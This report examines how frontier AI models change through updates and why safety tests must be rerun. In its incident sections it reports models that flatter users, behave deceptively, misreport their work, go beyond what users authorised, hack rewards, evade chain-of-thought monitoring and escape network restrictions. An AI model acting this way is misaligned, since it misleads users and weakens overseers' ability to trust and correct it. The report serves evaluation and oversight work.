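# Retesting AI models for safety after each update: release pace, triggers and the case for shorter tests

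## What changes in a model update, and what does safety testing check?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable. The companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before release. They may release a named successor within weeks, and they also make smaller changes to models already in use. After each change, the earlier test results may no longer hold, but rerunning every test takes money, time and scarce specialists.

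An update is any change to a deployed model or the system around it, from a one-line edit of its instructions to a complete retraining. A point release is a named new version within a model line, such as 5.2 following 5.1. A silent update is a change the developer makes to a model in service without telling users at the time.

### How developers make a model and put it into service

A model is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of those connections, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the developer produces a base model by feeding the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes tens or hundreds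 of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour through supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training needs less computing power, so a developer can make several released versions from one base model. According to the same review, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a model can become more capable without a new base.

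OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year, and OpenAI ran new post-training for each one. The reward signals covered correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer, and their relative weights shaped the model's behaviour. Staff often tested many small adjustments separately, merged them into a single model and then evaluated the result, so one update could contain many changes.

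Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints. The checkpoint that testers examine may differ from the one the company releases. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as good practice to test the model that will be released or one very similar to it. Some developers were trying to test a nearby checkpoint and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stayed within bounds, but the Forum called these techniques "not yet reliable".

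Published safety results can also mix versions of a model. A developer reports its safety tests in a system card, and an addendum to the card may cover a later version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines the card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic states that it tested the final released version. But some of the dangerous-capability figures were the highest values across several internal checkpoints, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest value is cautious, but it means that not every figure in the card describes the model that customers use.

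Customers also always use the weights as part of a larger system. The developer places standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of a conversation to guide how the model behaves in a given product. Tools let the model search the web, run code or operate a computer, and software called scaffolding lets it plan and act over many steps. Safeguards, which limit harm, include refusals trained into the weights and separate programs that filter outputs and monitor use. Serving software receives each request, selects the model to handle it and runs that model on the chips.

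### Kinds of update

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release by whether they happen in the model, in the system around it, or at the surface, where a chatbot and a programming interface may deliver different things under the same model name. They argue that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model. Changes can be divided more finely into seven kinds, based on what the developer alters.

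| Kind of update | What the developer does | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Repeats pre-training, then post-training | Yes, entirely |
| New post-training | Trains the same base model further or differently | Yes |
| Distilled or compressed version | Trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, or stores existing weights at lower numerical precision | Yes: different weights after distillation, rounded ones after compression |
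| System prompt change | Rewrites the standing instructions | No |
| New tools or longer running time | Connects web search, memory or a computer, or lets the model work longer on a task | No |
| Safeguard change | Alters a filter, the monitoring or the trained refusals | Only if the developer retrains the refusals |
| Serving change | Alters caching, routing or the software that runs the model | Usually not, though new routing can send a request to a different model |

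A model's name doesn't reliably show which of these has happened. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 have different names, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the Mythos version. A model can also change without a new name, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to two models that kept theirs. A company's disclosure can settle the question. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure document for the European Union, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of any earlier model. Software developers who need stability can often request a snapshot, an identifier for one fixed version, instead of a family name that the company may switch to a newer version.

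A model's behaviour can change even where the table's last column has a "no". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from spring 2026. On March 26 the company changed how its coding product stored a session's history, without changing the model's weights. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, to save users money. A bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users saw it forget things and make odd choices of tool. The change had passed human and automated code review and several layers of software tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

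Updates also commonly expand what a model can access. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an essay based on research by The Future Society, sorts 143 changelogs from five developers into eight types, including new features, such as web search in Mistral's chatbot, and launches on new platforms. It finds that 61.1% of the updates could raise systemic risk and 4.8% focused on safety and security. The first figure includes any update that expanded features or access, so it measures potential risk rather than how often harm followed.

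### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to draw out its best performance, for example in biology or hacking. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do, for example whether it deceives users or exceeds its instructions. An update can change a model's capabilities without changing its propensities, or the reverse.

Automated capability evaluations are the easiest to repeat. Software gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as biology problems, programming repairs or hacking exercises, and scores the answers. Testers often use a version of the model with reduced refusals, because a refusal can hide an ability that a determined attacker would reach anyway. A new base model, new post-training or distillation makes these scores out of date. New tools can do the same. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a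 model with internet access performs differently on the same assessment from one without it. A new system prompt matters less if testers use their own prompts. Results can also go out of date without an update, because outsiders keep finding better ways to prompt a model after its release, so the Forum suggests treating them as valid for a limited time.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model, partly by finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its trained refusals. Developers can save successful attacks and replay them on later models alongside new automated attacks, as OpenAI did with Astra. However, some of a newer model's advantage on replayed attacks may come from the choice of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's fixed set of attack prompts came from attacker models instructed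 to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to score badly on it. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which guards against a learned defence to familiar attacks but does not remove the bias against earlier models. New post-training and changes to safeguards are most likely to overturn a red team's findings. New tools add routes of attack that the team never tried. For example, a model that gains the ability to read web pages can encounter hostile instructions hidden in them.

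Human studies are slower. In an uplift study, one group of novices uses a model to attempt a task relevant to, for example, engineering a pathogen. A control group attempts the same task with only ordinary online resources, and the researchers compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies extremely resource intensive and suggests running them periodically, then carrying the findings over to representative models. For most updates, developers will therefore rely on human results from an earlier model. Those results seem least reliable after a large jump in capability, or when the update adds a kind of help that the participants did not have, such as a new type of input useful in a laboratory.

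The results of propensity evaluations probably go out of date fastest, because behaviour depends on the combination of weights, instructions, tools and task length. For Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that the model's awareness of being tested limits the conclusions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate the exact configuration they will deploy, since retained memory, tool policies and workflows can alter behaviour even when the weights are unchanged. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued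 in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

Tests of safeguards check whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop harmful use. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak evaluations of Astra without its production filters, but ran its evaluations for users under 18 with the protections for that group switched on. Changing a production filter would therefore not affect the jailbreak scores, but changing the protections for minors could make the under-18 results unreliable. A filter may also need retesting when the model changes, because it could miss harmful answers that the new model words differently.

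People outside the company can run any of these tests. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that in summer 2026 OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. Gray Swan, a testing company, publishes propensity results for many developers' models. One of its measures is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Silent updates are a particular problem for outside evaluators, who may not learn that the model they tested has changed. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine developers let outsiders verify that the model in service was the one in the safety documents.

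### Full assessments and short retests

A full assessment is the complete set of tests and risk analysis that a policy or law requires before a major release. A short retest is a smaller, mostly automated set that a developer runs on an update instead. A trigger is the written condition that determines whether an update gets a full assessment, a short retest or no testing.

Short retests usually compare the updated model with a reference model, an earlier model that was fully assessed. If the update scores no higher on dangerous capabilities and keeps equivalent safeguards, the developer argues that the conclusion of the earlier assessment still applies. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this reasoning for models well below a danger threshold but warns that it becomes less reliable close to one, where a small benchmark gain could correspond to real progress towards the threshold.

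OpenAI changes its graders, datasets and policies over time and advises against comparing new scores directly with those in older system cards. It reports new figures for the older models, but these are for their latest versions, which may differ from the versions it launched.

### Three hypothetical updates

Three invented cases, each with only one kind of change, allow a comparison of rules that use different terms. Real updates often combine several kinds of change. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for businesses that build on AI models, treats changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest case and recommends validating the new model with the old prompts first.

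Update A is new post-training on the same base model that raises a coding score by three points. Although the measured gain is small, the weights have changed, so any earlier test result that depends on them may no longer hold. The coding score does not measure whether the model also got better at hacking or whether its refusals changed. Apart from the coding score, the GPT-4o updates were of this type.

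Update B is a rewritten system prompt with unchanged weights. Earlier capability results should mostly still hold. Results on behaviour in the product may not, because even a few words can change how the model behaves. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding product that limited the length of the model's messages. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it. The drop was in coding quality, not safety.

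Update C leaves the model's weights unchanged but gives it new tools and lets it run for longer. The earlier capability scores may understate what the system can now do, and propensity tests on short tasks give little evidence of how it behaves on long ones. OpenAI made a comparable change on September 29, 2026, when it added an appendix on "dots" to the Astra system card. Dots are always-on agents that run on the model OpenAI had released 26 days earlier.

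## How often do frontier models change, and how many changes go unannounced?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new language models on at least 20 days between August 5, 2025 and June 9, 2026, about one every 16 days. The dates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models from many developers on a single capability index. The table counts days on which a company released at least one newly named model, excluding models whose weights anyone can download. GPT-5 and its two smaller versions came out together, so they count once. Epoch lists only models it has scored, so the counts are minimums and the true gaps may be shorter.

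| Developer | Release days, August 2025 to June 2026 | Median gap | Shortest and longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 37 days | 12 and 61 days |
| Anthropic | 9 | 41 days | 12 and 73 days |
| Google | 4 | 64 days | 29 and 89 days |

All three companies have released more models since. Anthropic's include Claude Opus 5.5 and two point releases of Claude Fable. It announced the second point release on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google's include Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Carbon, which appears in the benchmark comparison in The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*.

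OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists dated changes to its API, the programming interface through which other companies' software uses its models. It shows that OpenAI added new text models on 17 days from August 7, 2025 (GPT-5) to October 26, 2026 (GPT-6.1 Terra), with a median gap of 24 days. This count includes coding models but excludes image models, voice models and models restricted to approved users. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came later. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI compared the new Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, which puts Astra's launch after November 9.

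The pace is slower when we count only new version numbers. OpenAI moved to a new number eight times between GPT-5 and GPT-6.1, with a median gap of about seven and a half weeks.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.1 scored 149.8, slightly below GPT-5 at 150.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost six points above Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 scored less than one point above Opus 4.6. The estimates have wide margins (GPT-5's runs from about 147 to 156), so the small differences may be noise. But a point release can bring a large jump. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161 in June, and Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, puts Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. Epoch recalculates the index as it adds models, which can move older scores by a few points, but that would explain only part of the 13-point difference.

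### Why the pace rose

How much the pace has risen depends on the company and the starting date. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic's releases sped up noticeably in the second half of 2025. Claude Opus 4 came 87 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4.1 came 75 days after that. The median gap between releases was then 41 days.

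By the same measure, OpenAI's pace has hardly changed over the last two years. The median gap in its changelog was about 26 days from November 2024 to August 2025 and has been 24 days since. Most of its acceleration must have come earlier.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, links more frequent releases to progress in reasoning, which let the company build better models with less training than before. Reasoning models learn, largely in post-training, to work through a problem at length before answering, so a developer can improve one without waiting months for a new base model. OpenAI concluded that it needed capability evaluations that could keep up with faster releases, along with occasional deeper studies to check that the faster tests still worked. The framework doesn't give training times or costs, so outsiders can't check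 how much of the increase in releases is due to progress in reasoning.

Developers also get several releases from one set of research advances. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* states that the company trained them with similar methods. GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later.

Competition probably contributes as well. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and it scored above GPT-5.1 on Epoch's index. Twenty-three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on February 5, 2026. Releases this frequent will sometimes coincide by chance, so the dates alone are weak evidence of a race.

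### What public changelogs record

Counting model names misses most updates. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, collected 143 changelog entries from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI for October 2023 to January 2025. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* reports that these companies released a handful of new foundation models in 2024 but updated them hundreds of times.

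The researchers linked each of their eight types of update to sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its accompanying Code of Practice. The essay discusses new features, new platforms, expanded capabilities (such as longer outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet), minor performance improvements, changes to developer tools and safety enhancements. The finding that 61.1% of updates could raise systemic risk therefore seems to be based on the type of each update. It does not come from testing the models before and after. An iPhone app for Gemini, for example, can count as potentially raising risk because it reaches more people, even if the model is unchanged.

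The percentages also don't fit the total of 143 entries. No whole number of entries gives 61.1%, since 87 would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%. The 4.8% devoted to safety has the same problem, since six entries would be 4.2% and seven 4.9%. The researchers may have split some entries into several updates or left some out. The rough proportions are still informative, but "61.1% of 143 updates" is inaccurate.

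On standard benchmarks, the study also found that updated models scored on average 10.2% higher than the original releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning. Those gains may have built up over several updates, so they can't be taken as the effect of a typical update, but they show that models changed materially between major launches.

A changelog contains only what a company chose to publish, so the study couldn't estimate how many updates went unannounced. The study also ended before most current agent products existed. OpenAI's changelog for October 2026 shows how the mix of updates has shifted. Many of its 19 entries concern billing, voices or account settings. Only two introduced text models, one of them restricted to approved life-science researchers. Others expanded what agents could do. From October 23 an agent could schedule its own follow-up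 tasks, and from October 30 a customer could replace an agent's tools during a session. Both changes resemble the hypothetical Update C.

### How a model changes under the same name

Software requests a model either by a dated name, which always refers to the same snapshot, or by a moving name, which the developer can switch to a different snapshot without the customer doing anything.

OpenAI released a new snapshot of gpt-realtime-mini, a small voice model, on December 15, 2025, and switched the model's general name to that snapshot on January 13, 2026. Customers had four weeks to try the new version before the switch, and those who preferred the old one could keep it by requesting the snapshot dated October.

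The name "chat-latest" gives customers less control. It refers to a model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it will regularly update the underlying snapshot. OpenAI introduced the name on May 5, 2026, then changed the model behind it on May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7. In August, it also changed the name's meaning from the latest "Instant" model (the fast, conversational kind) to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI offers "chat-latest" for trying out improvements and recommends other models for production software.

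The changelog doesn't describe how the model's behaviour changed on any of these dates. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), written for ChatGPT users, report that the May 28 update made replies easier to read, with fewer long or bulleted answers. The notes have no entry for June 24 or August 6, so a user who relied on them would have missed both updates. That doesn't prove OpenAI kept the updates quiet, because the notes also lack an entry for the launch of GPT-5.5.

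Providers also retire fixed versions. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, less than four months after releasing it, and existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. Users know about a change like this but can't refuse it.

A clearer silent update changed how long a model spends reasoning. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also unintentionally lowered a third setting, Extended, which people choose when they want more careful work. OpenAI restored Extended on February 4 and explained the changes in a release note dated the same day. During those 25 days, anyone testing the model in ChatGPT with Extended selected would have measured a weaker system than they thought they had chosen.

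Edits to the system prompt can be just as hard to notice, since users don't normally see the prompt. OpenAI did announce one on January 22, when it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, a change close to the hypothetical Update B. In its note, OpenAI described the change in tone but didn't publish the wording.

Changes to serving software sometimes affect results. On February 3, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster through its API and told customers that the weights were unchanged. In September it found that a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images had made them worse at understanding those images. It fixed the bug three days after launch and recommended that customers who used images rerun their evaluations. When OpenAI fixed a smaller bug of the same kind in GPT-5.4 in March, it had told customers that they didn't need to do anything.

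Some changes reach only some users. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's notices, records an October 29 update that made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering. The update applied to signed-out users and people on the free and cheapest plans. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it affected only the fallback model that ChatGPT may use once they reach their message limit. After that date, "GPT-6 in ChatGPT" could refer to different models for different users.

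Developers sometimes announce a system change in advance. When OpenAI launched Astra, 9to5Mac reported that the company's coding product had an experimental feature for keeping notes across long tasks, which OpenAI planned to make the default in the following weeks. A tester could use that notice to run Astra with and without the feature.

### What developers promise to announce

After the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, OpenAI promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models even when it expected them to be subtle. The thinking-time reductions of January 2026 are hard to reconcile with that promise. OpenAI could reply that it had changed a setting, not the model, but users would notice the difference either way. In the February note, OpenAI promised to keep adjusting thinking times and to give users clear controls where the trade-offs were meaningful, but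 it did not promise to announce each adjustment.

Anthropic and Google have made narrower commitments, mostly about which model a name refers to. Anthropic stated in its developer documentation in late 2025 that a dated snapshot does not change, and it also published the system prompts of its Claude apps. Google promised in its Gemini documentation from the same period to give two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind a "latest" name. These commitments help customers who want stable weights, but they don't cover a new cache, a different filter or a software fault, any of which can alter what a customer receives from an unchanged snapshot.

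### How outsiders detect a silent update

The same model can give different answers to the same question, so a single strange reply isn't evidence of an update. An outsider has to compare many answers from two dates to detect an update.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first results, the March version correctly identified 97.6% of a set of prime numbers and the June version only 2.4%. The share of coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

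Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study confused a change in behaviour with a loss of ability. Because all the numbers in the test were prime, a model that switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" would drop from a near-perfect score to near zero without getting any worse at mathematics. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure even when the code was correct.

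Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about the score expected from random guessing. The objection therefore explains much of the original result but perhaps not all of it. A change in behaviour can matter in practice even if the model has lost no ability, since a program that required plain code would have stopped working.

Later methods test only whether two interfaces serve the same model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to both interfaces and collected several answers to each. They measured how much the two sets of answers differed, then compared this with the difference expected by chance if one model had produced them all. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the altered models they tried it on. They also tested 31 commercial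 interfaces offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

That comparison was possible because anyone can download Llama. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their main models, so an outsider has to save a model's answers and compare later answers with them. The test can then show that something changed after the first sample, but not whether that sample came from the version the developer had tested for safety.

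A cheaper method uses the probabilities that some interfaces return alongside their text. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and calculates a probability for each possible next one. Chauvin and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly request a single token, average the reported probabilities and check whether the averages change over time. They could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method works only if the developer supplies the probabilities. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra without them, so outsiders monitoring that model have to compare its text instead, which takes far more samples.

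Neither method identifies why a model's answers shifted, since a new system prompt, retrained weights and a serving bug can all have that effect. Even a statistically clear shift may be harmless. Testers also have to sample the product that people use. A team that monitored only the main GPT-6 model on a paid ChatGPT account would have missed the October 29 update, however many answers it collected.

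## Can a small update make a model less safe?

Small updates have made models less safe in several documented cases, including one in a product with 500 million weekly users. The causes ranged from new post-training to a few lines in a system prompt. In experiments, fine-tuning and compression have had similar effects. Other updates have improved safety or left it roughly unchanged, and the public record is too incomplete to show how often each happens.

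### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out new post-training for GPT-4o. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they seemed to want to hear. OpenAI later acknowledged that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied lines that celebrated hunger.

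The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes give a thumbs-up to answers that merely agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

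OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler explanation three days earlier: too much weight on short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, but if the fault came from a combination of changes, as in the later explanation, testing each change separately could not have revealed it. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the changes, so the later explanation remains the company's plausible diagnosis of its own mistake.

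Before launch, OpenAI had tested the model with automated evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, as well as chat performance and personality. The results "generally looked good". It had also given the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of everyone else. These users seemed to like it, but people tend to like flattery, so a test that measures approval can't distinguish a better answer from a more ingratiating one.

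OpenAI's safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. It measured some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but mainly to track progress. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

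The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who reported after talking to the model that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI found the fault by monitoring early use and reading users' feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which was much faster than a full rollback but only reduced the problem. It started the rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours to complete it, to avoid causing new problems across the service. About five days passed between the start of the rollout and the return of the old version.

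OpenAI treated the update's excessive flattery as a safety problem, listing mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its concerns. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise describes a model that endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, but concluded afterwards that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It added sycophancy tests to its deployment process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify.

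### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

Seventeen months later, OpenAI found a problem in internal tests before release. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned October successor to the weeks-old GPT-6 Astra. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI gave no new date.

The new model wrote better than its predecessor, handled complex jobs with less help and showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it behaved more deceptively, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond what the user had authorised without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI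 pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes it turning to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

These gains and losses may be connected. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks could also teach it to treat a missing permission as an obstacle to get past. The extra persistence would raise the model's score on a coding or office-work benchmark.

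OpenAI had not identified the cause of the regression when it announced the decision. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company hoped to reuse the base model for later GPT-6 models, which suggests that it suspected the post-training and not the base. OpenAI also said the decision was separate from its pause in training that month, which followed an agent's escape from network restrictions. Public accounts give no scores for the regression, so outsiders can't judge how large it was or how far the model fell below OpenAI's bar.

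OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, has a section on "blocker deception". According to the card, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, but without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of it remains.

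OpenAI also found that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. According to thezvi, this partly mitigated the problem. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Developers read that reasoning for signs of misconduct, so this change could weaken a safeguard around the model as well as the model's own behaviour.

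A point release can also become more dangerous by becoming more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first OpenAI release to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, which means it can give real help with research on the next generation of models. Even if it were no more likely to misbehave than GPT-6 Astra, its misbehaviour could do more harm.

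### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs an account on the social network X that replies to users' posts with its Grok model. Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed the account's system prompt to direct Grok towards a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, and users soon noticed.

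The next day, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from editing them without review and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

The second incident began less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when xAI updated software that fed instructions to the same account. The update accidentally restored instructions that xAI had stopped using. Over the next day, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI noticed bad answers on the morning of July 8 and switched off the account's replies that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

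xAI's apology of July 12 explains how it traced the cause. Engineers varied the instructions and watched how the answers changed, which led them to three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values, so it echoed extremist posts instead of declining to answer or disagreeing. xAI stated that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

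That account may be incomplete. A few days before the incident, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line on July 8. Outsiders can't separate its effect from that of the old instructions. Both explanations involve instructions rather than retraining, so the July 2025 incident is the clearest public example of a serious safety failure caused by an update like the hypothetical Update B. The apology didn't mention any safety test of the new software before it went live. Testing Grok's weights under a different prompt would not have helped.

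### Anthropic's serving faults

The best-documented failures in serving software reduced quality, but it is unknown whether they also reduced safety. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September of that year and affected several Claude models.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. The system also tended to keep sending a user's requests to the same kind of server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

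The other two faults affected how the software chose each token. A misconfiguration on August 25 occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious errors. A separate change to the code that selects tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. This bug sometimes made the software drop the most probable token.

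Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may not detect the mistake. The symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, which made users' reports look contradictory. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults appeared. Anthropic then began developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that customers use.

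The postmortem includes no refusal rates or other safety results. Random characters seem more likely to spoil an answer than to make it dangerous, so safety may not have suffered much. But evaluations that missed a visible loss of quality could also have missed a small change in refusals. The caching bug in Claude Code in spring 2026 might also have made the model lose track of a limit the user set earlier, but Anthropic reported only a loss of quality.

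### Experiments with fine-tuning

Experiments can isolate the effect of a single change by comparing a model before and after it, which is rarely possible with incidents. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested two models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned both on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, with no harmful material. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5.

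After training on Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to about 32% of the requests got the worst grade, up from about 6%. The rate for Llama 2 rose from under 1% to about 16%. The researchers suggested that the new training partly undid the models' earlier safety training. They also pointed to a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. The right response to everyday tasks is nearly always to comply, so training on them can push a model towards complying in general.

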